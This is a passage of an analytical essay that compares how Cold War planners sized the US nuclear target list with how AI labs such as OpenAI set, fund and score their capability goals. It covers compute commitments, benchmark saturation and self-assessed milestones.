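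Accounts differ on who wanted the review. GAO reports that the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs started it in November 1989. Dick Cheney, then the secretary, later recalled ordering one in 1990, according to The Cipher Brief. A former senior military official told the Los Angeles Times that military leaders had asked for it because the forces had "taken on a life of their own". General Lee Butler, then in charge of strategic plans for the Joint Chiefs, helped push for it. But Kaplan describes Joint Staff officers fiercely resisting Miller's inquiries. Both accounts may be right, since a few senior officers could have wanted a review while their staffs tried to protect the plan.

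Miller, his colleague Gil Klinger and a small team did most of the work on the review. They gained access to the targeting database, but they also needed to know how the planners had chosen the weapons. A lieutenant colonel from the planning staff was working in Miller's office, and some suspected him of keeping watch on Miller. He gave Miller a thick volume called the Blue Book, which contained the formulas and assumptions that determined which weapons would strike each target and how many were needed. With the book and Cheney's authority, the team could recalculate the plan. GAO, which was describing the targeting process for Congress at the same time, received no details of the review.

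They found excess of several kinds:

- The plan aimed 17 weapons at the area around Tiksi, an Arctic airfield where Soviet bombers might land after attacking the United States. The weather made it unusable for more than half the year.
- To stop the Soviet Union from making tanks, the plan attacked the tanks, the factory, the steel mill that supplied it, the plant that processed the ore and the mine.
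- It assigned 725 weapons to transport. The planners had picked every railway yard and railway bridge above a certain size, including some the Soviet military did not use, and had left out road bridges.
- Within 50 miles of Moscow it aimed 689 weapons. In one case, planners working separately had given a factory, the Ministry of Defence and a railway yard their own weapons, though a single explosion could have covered all three, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* recounts.

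The last of these is odd, because the planners' procedure had included combining neighbouring targets since 1960. Evidently they did not always follow it.

Klinger also asked a planner how many weapons the country needed. The planner said the staff had no authority to work that out; they aimed the weapons they were given at the targets on their list. Klinger concluded that the plan depended on the supply of weapons, not on any demand for them.

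The rule against setting requirements dated from 1960, when the Navy feared that the Air Force would use the war plan to control its budget and wanted to stop the plan from generating demands for weapons. *History of the United States Strategic Command* (Clark, Giroux and White, 2004) confirms that the original compromise kept the planners out of decisions about future forces, and that staying out became "a matter of organizational dogma". The rule also meant that the people who knew the plan best never asked whether it was too big.

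Others at SAC could ask for weapons. A separate office defended SAC's funding, and in 1990 SAC's commander, General Jack Chain, told Congress that he needed 10,000 weapons because he had 10,000 targets. If the planners had lengthened their list to use the weapons they had, Chain was using a list that earlier purchases had lengthened to justify keeping or replacing those weapons. This supports the third claim about a ratchet, that what an organization has already built gives it reasons to build more. But Congress did not have to accept his argument, and the arsenal was already shrinking.

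The review did not cut any of the 69 warheads that the plan assigned to an anti-missile site near Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport. The guidance called for near-certain destruction, and SAC's intelligence officers thought the site's interceptors were very good. If the site had three parts and each warhead had an 18% chance of getting through and destroying the part it was aimed at, it would take 23 warheads to be 99% sure of destroying each part, or 69 in all. With an 80% chance, nine would be enough. The review team had access to the planners' calculations but not to accurate information about Soviet defences. Western inspectors who visited after the Cold War found that the system could not have stopped a single warhead.

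### Reconciling the numbers

The Los Angeles Times reported in 1991 that the review had removed about 1,000 targets in Eastern Europe, including steel mills in Bulgaria and tank factories in Czechoslovakia. In the Soviet Union, the review removed dubious targets such as unmanned command posts and reserve airstrips. It also lowered some required probabilities of damage and changed the rules that had put four or more weapons on a single important site.

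Butler took command of SAC in January 1991. He writes in *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace* that until then he had never had access to the whole plan, even when he was responsible for policy on it in Washington. He spent the next three years examining every target. A later Los Angeles Times article, *U.S. Reviews Its Strategic Nuclear Deterrence Plans*, measured the change from 1989 to the collapse of the Soviet Union.

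| Source | Period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kristensen | Mid-1980s to 1991 | 16,000 targets | 7,000 |
| Los Angeles Times, 1991 | The 1989–91 review | 8,500 Soviet-bloc targets | At least 20% fewer |
| Los Angeles Times, after the Soviet collapse | From 1989 | not given | More than a third fewer |
| Butler | 1991 to 1994 | 12,500 targets | 3,000 |
| Kaplan, in Energy Skeptic | The review and its sequel | 12,000 weapons | 5,888, then 3,500 |

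The figures for 1991 agree fairly well, since 20% off 8,500 leaves 6,800, close to Kristensen's 7,000. The starting figures are harder to reconcile. If a fall of more than a third left about 7,000 targets, the list had at least 10,500 in 1989, which is near Chain's 10,000. *The Phoenix Study*, an account of a later SAC study, gives a cut of 2,500 after an order from Cheney, which would imply a starting list of 9,500. The list therefore probably had between 8,500 and 10,500 targets shortly before the cuts, depending on the date and whether the count covered only the Soviet bloc.

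The reforms of 1985–88 may account for part of the drop from 16,000, but that figure may also include some of the larger inventory from which planners chose their targets. Butler's 12,500 is also high for 1991. He was speaking years later and may have confused the number of targets with the number of weapons at the time, which was close to 12,500. His final figure of 3,000 fits unofficial estimates from the following years.

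The number of weapons needed fell by a larger share than the number of targets. If the target list shrinks by a third and the weapons needed shrink by half, weapons per target fall by a quarter. York had told McNamara thirty years earlier that relaxing the damage criteria would save weapons without removing any targets, and the review relaxed them somewhat.

### What the Soviet retreat and the treaties did

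The Soviet Union was withdrawing from Eastern Europe during the review, and the Los Angeles Times reported that this directly removed about 10% of the targets. By these figures, the withdrawal explains less than a third of the cut. The rest came from reading the president's guidance more realistically and from taking account of effects beyond blast, such as fallout. The main Soviet threat remained, since Pentagon officials believed that improvements to Soviet long-range forces were continuing unabated.

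The indirect effect of the retreat may have been much larger. The review began in the month the Berlin Wall fell. A defence secretary who accepted lower odds of destroying Soviet targets in 1991 took a smaller political risk than he would have in 1983. The reforms of 1985–88 suggest that some change was possible earlier, but they cut far less.

Budget cuts reduced the number of weapons more directly. The Pentagon expected its spending to fall by a quarter by 1995. It planned to buy at most 75 B-2 bombers instead of 132 and to halve the Minuteman force to 500. START, the arms treaty of July 1991, nominally limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but its counting rules allowed about 8,500. The review's figure of 5,888 was well below 8,500, but so close to 6,000 that the team may have had the nominal limit in mind.

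On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he was withdrawing most short-range nuclear weapons and taking bombers off alert, without waiting for a treaty. Few of the short-range weapons had anything to do with SAC's target list, but they made up a large part of the total stockpile, which fell by more than a quarter within a year.

Bush could act this quickly partly because the services agreed. Navy captains disliked carrying nuclear weapons, which kept their ships out of some allied ports, and Army commanders in Europe found theirs a burden to guard. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled that even the Army's chief of staff supported the cut, and that it won approval in ten minutes. The Army had contemplated 151,000 nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and its change of mind is good evidence that requirements depended on how much a service expected to benefit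 from the weapons.

The review also helped with later cuts. Kaplan writes that Bush knew from the revised plan that deep reductions were feasible. He also writes that officers accepted fewer warheads on each land-based missile partly because the review had shown they had far more warheads than they needed.

### The planners regain influence

A few weeks before Bush's announcement, SAC finished its Phoenix Study, the source of the rule of 20 warheads for every eight aiming points. In June 1992 the new US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) replaced SAC and also took over planning for the Navy's weapons. STRATCOM also advised on future forces and arms control, which ended the separation between planning and requirements that had lasted since 1960.

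Kristensen argues that STRATCOM used this position to control how far the cuts went. In November 1992 it briefed Cheney and Powell on the force it preferred. Two months later Bush signed START II, which set a ceiling of 3,500 warheads. Kristensen writes that STRATCOM's preference "essentially became the nation's nuclear posture".

In 1993 STRATCOM compared nine possible nuclear forces in a study called Sun City. Six had 3,500 warheads and three had many fewer. STRATCOM had already recommended Option 1, and it gave the others a "penalty for capability lost as compared to Option 1", so a force with fewer weapons or less variety could hardly score higher on that measure. Sun City rated Option 1 the best. STRATCOM took part in almost every stage of the Clinton administration's 1994 review of nuclear forces, which adopted much the same force.

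A 1996 STRATCOM paper recommended against going below 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. In March 1997 the American and Russian presidents agreed on that range for the next treaty. The paper also warned against closing many more missile silos, because this "erodes the number of [Russian] strategic targets in the U.S." The argument has some logic, since a country with very few silos is easier to disarm in a surprise attack.

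The matching numbers do not prove that STRATCOM got its way. Its officers may have recommended what they expected the administration to want, and Kristensen grants that they were not the only influence. STRATCOM's minimum also fell by at least 1,000 warheads in three years, so if it was trying to limit cuts, it did not fully succeed. But as targets in Russia disappeared, planners gave more attention to China. An extended version of Sun City included thirteen pages on possible wars with China, and in 1998 STRATCOM put China back into the SIOP after a 16-year absence.

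STRATCOM also favoured keeping warheads in storage when a treaty removed them from missiles, in case Russia became hostile again. Kristensen estimated in 2001 that the United States would have enough warheads in reserve to return from the START II level to the START I level. Such a cut reduces the number of weapons ready to use, but a later government can reverse it without building anything.

### After New START

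START II never took effect, because Russia and the United States could not agree about missile defence. The 2010 New START treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. President Obama told his advisers, "Let's stipulate that this is all insane", but decided he lacked the political support to go further. Perkovich writes that from Nixon onward, members of Congress, military officers and weapons laboratories demanded money for new weapons in return for supporting the ratification of arms control treaties.

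In 2017 an aide showed President Trump a chart of the arsenal's decline from a peak of 32,000 weapons, meaning it as a success story. Trump asked why he couldn't have that many. His advisers cited cost, practical obstacles and legal restrictions, and argued that the smaller force did its job better. New START, the main legal restriction, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

China has expanded its arsenal to roughly 600 warheads and built more than 300 new missile silos. In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress argued that the United States must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and that planned U.S. forces would not be enough. Supporters of a larger force want to put some stored warheads back on existing missiles.

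The number of extra warheads that China's silos justify depends on the rule for setting requirements. A planner who wants two warheads for each of 300 silos needs 600, or almost 40% of what New START allowed. Under a rule like McNamara's, new silos justify more warheads only if China's missiles could destroy American forces before those forces could retaliate. Supporters of more warheads reply that a president needs to be able to limit the damage from a Chinese attack, which was also the best argument for counterforce against the Soviet Union. In 2020, Perkovich preferred to offer Russia reciprocal cuts and seek a promise from China not to expand its arsenal, but China has expanded it since then.

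## How AI labs set and score their capability goals

Historians of nuclear planning can read directives, staff histories and parts of the war plans. AI labs have released much less about how they choose their goals. OpenAI's roadmap for automating its own research has perhaps the fullest public record, because the company announced two target dates in October 2025 and reported in September 2026 that it had met the first.

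### OpenAI's two dates

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, presented the roadmap on a livestream. They wanted an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes an intern that would significantly speed up human research and a researcher that could run projects on its own. Altman wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal".

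Pachocki sets OpenAI's long-term research goals, according to Heaven (2026) in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki gives two reasons for the goal of automating research. He thinks it is the only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier, and he wants AI systems to help with alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people would consider right. The goal already affects what OpenAI trains its models to do. The Information reported that it was one reason for the company's focus on coding, since a model that writes code can help run experiments.

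OpenAI has kept March 2028 as the date for its research goal but has changed the goal's wording. In October 2025, Altman called the goal "a true automated AI researcher". In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction of our research" alongside the company's own researchers. In September, OpenAI was again aiming for an automated researcher, but one working under human supervision. A system that did 30% of the research alongside OpenAI's staff might meet the June version of the goal but not the October one.

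### From a trend to a date

OpenAI hasn't published the calculation behind either date, but Pachocki explains the general reasoning. Around 2017, several of the company's projects improved consistently with more computing power, so it sought far more than it had planned and concentrated on a few lines of research that could use it. He thinks that over periods of several years, AI still becomes more intelligent as labs train it on larger computers.

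To get from there to a date, a planner needs a measure of ability that grows at a steady rate. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes about half the time. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that this had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace among the newest models. If the horizon is now T₀ and doubles every d months, the wait until it reaches T is:

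months = d × log₂(T / T₀)

According to TechCrunch, Pachocki said on the livestream that current models have a horizon of about five hours. If an intern has to handle tasks that take three eight-hour days, or 24 hours, that horizon has to double about 2.3 times.

| Doubling time | When the horizon reaches 24 hours | Horizon in March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Summer 2026 | 95 working days |
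| 7 months | February 2027 | 11 working days |

OpenAI's first date falls between the two, so a calculation like this could have produced it. The second date depends much more on the assumed pace. By March 2028, a system would be able to do a project of more than four months on the faster trend, but only about two weeks' work on the slower one. Whether either system would count as an automated researcher depends on the definition.

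### Buying computing power years ahead

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts, roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. He put the cost at $1.4 trillion over the years, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. He hoped eventually to add a gigawatt every week at about $20 billion each, which would cost just over $1 trillion a year, but he said this would require more confidence in future models and revenue.

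OpenAI had committed to buying computing power because it expected better models, and Pachocki expected those improvements to come largely from more computing power.

The wait for a data centre can be as long as the roadmap. In August 2026 OpenAI secured up to about 8 gigawatts at a site in Ohio, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Only the first tenth of that should be running by 2028, the year the automated researcher is due. Nvidia, which makes the chips, is backing the first phase with as much as $105 billion. OpenAI also signs smaller contracts, such as a six-year deal in November for 457 megawatts from TensorWave (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026).

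Estimates of what one lab has promised to spend can differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different things. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts signed contracts at face value. Anthropic's figures are better documented than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) uses the first version of Anthropic's filing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) uses an amended one. For OpenAI, Futurism repeats a CNBC report of what the company told investors.

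| Lab | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.4 trillion | Commitments announced in October 2025 | The Decoder |
| OpenAI | About $600 billion | Target for computing spending by 2030 | Futurism |
| OpenAI | $730 billion | Signed contracts, November 2026 | AIStockWire |
| Anthropic | At least $475 billion | Cloud computing only | Kahn |
| Anthropic | $672 billion | Signed contracts, November 2026 | AIStockWire |
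| Anthropic | $901 billion | All purchases and leases to 2045 | EconoTimes |

Planned spending through 2030 probably fell by about a third, to $600 billion. Altman's earlier $1.4 trillion covered about eight years, and at an even pace, roughly $900 billion of it would have been spent by the end of 2030. Futurism treats the change as a cut of more than half because it compares the $600 billion with the full $1.4 trillion.

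Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers, so it owes nearly three times what it would spend in a year at that rate. AIStockWire classes $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can leave some of them if the supplier breaks the contract. The terms for cancelling most of OpenAI's contracts are not public.

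In December 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described how he decides how much computing power to buy. If he buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if he buys too much, the company can't pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so it expects about a nine-in-ten chance of doing better. The amount still depends on the forecast. If Anthropic doubled its revenue estimate in every scenario, it could buy twice as much under the same rule.

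### How OpenAI decided it had an intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition has no pass mark, such as a required success rate. As Gear Live (2026) pointed out, OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

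The most quoted measurement is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. OpenAI calculated agent-workdays by dividing its agents' total running time by eight hours. The figure therefore means 24.8 hours of running time for each person's workday, about the same as giving everyone one agent that runs around the clock. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the people worked.

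*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune) described this as more than three days of research output for every human day. But OpenAI measured effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. A person who did the same would too, so the comparison isn't biased in an obvious direction, but it doesn't measure how much research got done.

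OpenAI also reported that its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noticed that the median had been about $150 in June and rose steeply from late July. His best guess was that staff had just gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, much of the rise came within weeks of staff getting a single new model.

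The evidence closest to the definition is agents' success rate on the tasks researchers gave them, which generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and the definition includes tasks several times longer. That much intervention is compatible with an intern who works "under human direction", but it would be a poor result for an independent researcher.

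An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with unclear outcomes. Suppose 60 tasks out of 100 succeed, 20 fail and 20 are unclear. The reported rate would be 75%, but the true rate could be from 60% to 80%. OpenAI has not published the share of unclear cases, so we don't know how large the error could be.

OpenAI acknowledged other weaknesses. Each researcher ran more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but researchers also had much more computing power. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't rise as fast as its individual measurements, because the tasks that agents do badly would become the new bottlenecks. If agents did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at the old speed, the project would go only twice as fast, however many agent-workdays went into it.

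### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish

The leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind are better known for forecasts than for dated goals. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given roughly even odds of human-level AI by 2030. A forecast commits a company to less than a goal does, because it can be wrong without anyone at the company having failed. But forecasts and goals are hard to separate when the forecaster is also building the system and buying the computers.

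Anthropic has revealed more than OpenAI about its finances. It also let METR examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research, but it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company now intends to set up its own data centres.

Google DeepMind's planning is harder to follow from outside. Its parent company designs chips, owns data centres and rents both to other labs, so DeepMind doesn't need to sign the kind of public contract listed in AIStockWire's ledger. The parent reports capital spending for the whole group, and that figure includes computing for search, advertising and cloud customers.

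### The life of a benchmark

All three labs publish benchmark scores when they release a model. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly a hard test can become too easy. Epoch released the first three tiers in November 2024, when the best models solved under 2% of the problems. As models improved, it added a harder fourth tier in July 2025, with research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score on that tier was about 5% at the start. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026).

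Tier 4 has only a few dozen problems, so a score of 97.6% leaves about one unsolved. Scores will start low again on any harder set that replaces it.

The Remote Labor Index is at an earlier stage. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video, and had people judge whether an AI agent's work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. In November 2026, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

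Percentage scores make the two histories look less similar than they are, because the scores change slowly near 0% and 100% even if models improve steadily. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, don't have this problem.

| Benchmark | First best score | Later best score | Time between | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% | 97.6% | 14 months | About 770-fold |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% | 13 months | About 27-fold |

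If the odds on the Remote Labor Index kept growing at the same rate, the score would reach 90% about ten months later, in September 2027. Extrapolating this way can turn a record of past scores into a target with a date. But two points are a weak basis for a forecast, and the result depends heavily on which models are included, since one model available in the same autumn scored 21% and another scored 41%.

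### How scores can mislead

A lab that tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score tends to overstate how good the model is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let a few companies test versions privately and withhold the results they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed the paper's conclusions.

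Testing many versions can raise a lab's best score by chance alone. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and random variation in the votes typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would remove that advantage, but the lab would still have learned which style of answer visitors like, and that knowledge can help it raise a model's rank without making the model more useful for anything else.

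Another worry is that a lab may have access to the test questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to many of its problems and solutions, but Epoch did not make this clear until January 2025. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and Epoch held some problems back as a check.

A model can also score high and still be unreliable. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, assembled 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that some model had got wrong. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the researchers repeated the questions, varied them slightly and counted only consistent success, the average fell to 86%.

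If a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly each time it is asked, its chance of being right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or 86%. If it instead always failed the same 3% of questions, it would still score 97% when required to be right all five times. The drop therefore suggests that many of the errors were scattered across questions the models could usually answer. Such errors matter for an automated researcher, whose work depends on long chains of steps. At 97% per step, a 20-step task that allows no mistakes would succeed only 54% of the time.

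### What outsiders cannot see

Labs may have internal goals that they never announce, and outsiders can't count the ones they have dropped. OpenAI chose to publish its two dates. A lab could build an excellent record by publishing only the goals it expected to meet, just as a company could improve its apparent performance by submitting 27 models and publishing one score.

Unreleased models are another gap in what outsiders can see of a lab's progress. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had no complete internal system significantly more advanced than those it had released. By July 2026 it had one, GPT-6 Astra, which it released to the public in early September. For at least six weeks, people outside the company were judging its progress from older models. Pachocki expects AI to drive its own development soon, but he bases this on "internal results" that readers of his essay can't check.

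It is also unclear how much benchmark scores affect budgets. Pachocki writes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, which would tend to raise scores faster than usefulness. But he also believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, and says the company has chosen not to because automating research is more urgent. In that case, at least, OpenAI put its roadmap ahead of higher scores.

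OpenAI has published one detailed example of how it moves computing power between projects. On 7 August 2026 it restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and over the following week the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by about 2%.

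## The case that AI labs' goals ratchet in the same way

When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, it quickly reassigned most of the freed GPUs to other models. Similarly, the nuclear planners in Nebraska added targets in 1960 to use all their alert weapons. Someone who thinks AI labs' goals ratchet would say that both organizations had the hardware first and then found a use for it.

Labs would keep expensive machines busy even without a ratchet, though, because that is ordinary management. The argument also needs an explanation of why labs raise their goals and why they don't lower them again.

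### Rivals as a reason for more

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to Yi-Ling Liu's account in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which cites the New Yorker. SAC had also asked for weapons for Soviet sites it hadn't found, but it could at least cite an intelligence forecast.

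OpenAI pointed to China again in its suggestions to the Trump administration for a national AI plan. Liu found more than 30 mentions of the country, with at least one in every proposal, including the one for building data centres faster.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that American companies are really racing one another and using Chinese AGI to justify the race. If they are right, the companies resemble the Air Force and the Navy, which competed for the same budget while citing the Soviet threat.

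In these examples, companies cite a rival to get money and lighter regulation. None shows a lab rewriting its roadmap because a competitor had released a better model. Labs may well do that, but they don't publish drafts of their roadmaps. Benchmarks leave a clearer record. For example, Epoch AI added a harder tier to FrontierMath as models improved. Epoch is not a lab, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development.

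### When the reason lapses

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl warn against mistaken races, using the missile gap and the first atomic bomb as examples. Many scientists worked on the bomb because they feared a German one. In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, but the Americans didn't know this. When it became fairly clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The war against Japan gave some of them another reason to continue.

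Belfield and Ruhl thought talk of an "AI gap" with China could lead to a similar mistake. They cited Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who pointed out that a country can easily fake progress in AI, and others may then spend heavily trying to match it. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles had roughly that effect.

Some evidence suggests that fear of China has outlasted the facts behind it. Liu notes that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and that its government has made no concerted attempt to centralize computing power, as a large state project would require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The race argument also persisted after the policy it had supported was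 reversed. Officials under President Biden restricted chip sales to China to win the race, but David Sacks, a White House adviser under President Trump, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips.

These sources are not independent, because Liu and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote a paper and Rendall and his colleagues rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh. A company could also fear Chinese competitors without believing in a state project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves say some Chinese models matched the best Western ones in 2024.

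A better test would be a lab that dropped a capability goal because the goal had served its purpose. Google DeepMind came close in May 2017, when its program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, and the company retired it from competition. But DeepMind then chose a broader target, and by the end of the year it had announced a successor that taught itself Go without studying human games and another that also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi. OpenAI likewise reported in September 2026 that it had its research intern, and kept the automated researcher as its next goal. There is no well-known case of a lab deciding that its models were good enough.

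Perhaps that is because labs choose purposes they can never fully achieve. Pachocki wants to automate research partly so that OpenAI can stay at the frontier, and the frontier moves whenever a competitor improves. Suppose two labs each want to be 10% better than the other on some measure, and both start at 100. One goes to 110, the other to 121, and the first to 133. After ten such moves the leader is at 259, and the other lab still has a reason to go higher. Eisenhower's war aim to "prevail" had a similar effect, since what it required depended on Soviet forces.

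### What the labs have already built

Computing power that a lab has already committed to paying for can make new goals worth pursuing. Suppose a data centre will cost $10 billion, and the lab must pay $8 billion of that even if it never switches the machines on. A research project worth $3 billion is then worth running because going ahead adds only $2 billion in costs, though the project would not have justified the data centre in the first place. The lab's goals would ratchet if it later counted the project among its normal needs when deciding how large the next data centre should be. SAC did something like this when it projected its future needs from the current plan's targets.

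The labs' long contracts make the first step likely. No published plan shows the second.

The dangers of existing models can also become a reason to build better ones. Pachocki warns that AI systems are already superhuman at breaking into computers, and writes that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn calls this reasoning circular. American missiles similarly prompted the Soviets to build missiles that then became American targets, though a lab's own models can help create the danger themselves. But defences could be needed even if OpenAI stopped, because other companies would still have dangerous models. Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, so he does not treat the danger only as a reason to go faster.

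AI that speeds up research could make the loop stronger than the nuclear one, because a bomb in storage could not help design the next one. Suppose a goal would take researchers 24 months, and AI agents can do half the work four times as fast. The work would then take 15 months. The lab could finish nine months early, keep the original date and spend less, or choose a harder goal. If it always chose a harder goal, each improvement in AI would make its roadmap more ambitious. OpenAI's behaviour doesn't clearly fit this pattern, since it reported faster research in 2026 but did not bring forward its date for the automated researcher or make that goal more ambitious.

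A technology can also become hard to give up because people have organized their lives around it. Rendall's summary of *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in* (2026) makes this argument about nuclear weapons. When they were new, leaders disagreed about how dangerous they were. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had come to depend on the weapons and found them hard to eliminate. He thinks AI may follow the same course. His argument explains why a government might keep a dangerous technology, but not why it would keep asking for more of it.

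### Setting the goal and marking the result

The planning staff in Nebraska wrote the war plan and estimated what it would destroy, and OpenAI defined what would count as an AI research intern and then judged that it had built one. In both cases outsiders had little chance to check the result. But the two organizations had reasons to err in opposite directions. Underestimating the damage could help SAC ask for more weapons, while reporting success can help a lab attract customers and investors for its next model.

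Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to AI companies deciding how much risk the public should accept. They contrast the companies with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy technologists should measure risks and leave elected representatives and regulators to decide which ones to accept. Their criticism is about safety standards, but it also applies to capability goals. Their picture of the nuclear era is too flattering if it is meant to cover the war plan. Reactor safety was partly a public matter, but the officers who wrote SIOP-62 used damage criteria that hardly any civilian had seen.

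Benchmarks may also distort goals, as the focus on blast damage did in Eden's account, because researchers can score some abilities much more easily than others. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could disagree about which is ahead. But the error may be the opposite of the one in nuclear planning. Planners who ignored fire underestimated what each weapon could do and asked for more of them. If a benchmark makes a model look more useful than it is, a lab could conclude that it needs less computing power for a given task, or investors could overestimate the value of funding more computing power.

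Labs keep some of their best models and internal measurements secret, as SAC did with its plan. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would increase secrecy, but they do not yet see the level of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

The record supports some of these parallels much better than others:

| Mechanism | Nuclear planning | AI labs | Basis for the parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing a rival to get resources | Bomber and missile gaps | Lobbying that invokes China | Evidence, though mostly about money and regulation |
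| Finding a use for spare hardware | Targets added for available weapons | GPUs moved to other models | Evidence from one week at one lab |
| Building current uses into the next request | SAC's projections | Plans for the next data centre | Resemblance |
| Scoring one's own work | Damage estimates by the planning staff | OpenAI's research intern | Evidence |
| Favouring what is easy to measure | Blast without fire | Benchmark scores | Resemblance, possibly with the opposite error |
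| Keeping outsiders from checking | A secret war plan | Unreleased models and redacted data | Evidence of secrecy, but not that it raised any goal |

### The bomb race and the target list

Writers on AI draw heavily on nuclear history, but seldom on how planners decided how many weapons to have. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four subjects, none of which is war planning: the early development of the technology, international security, international agreements and domestic safety rules.

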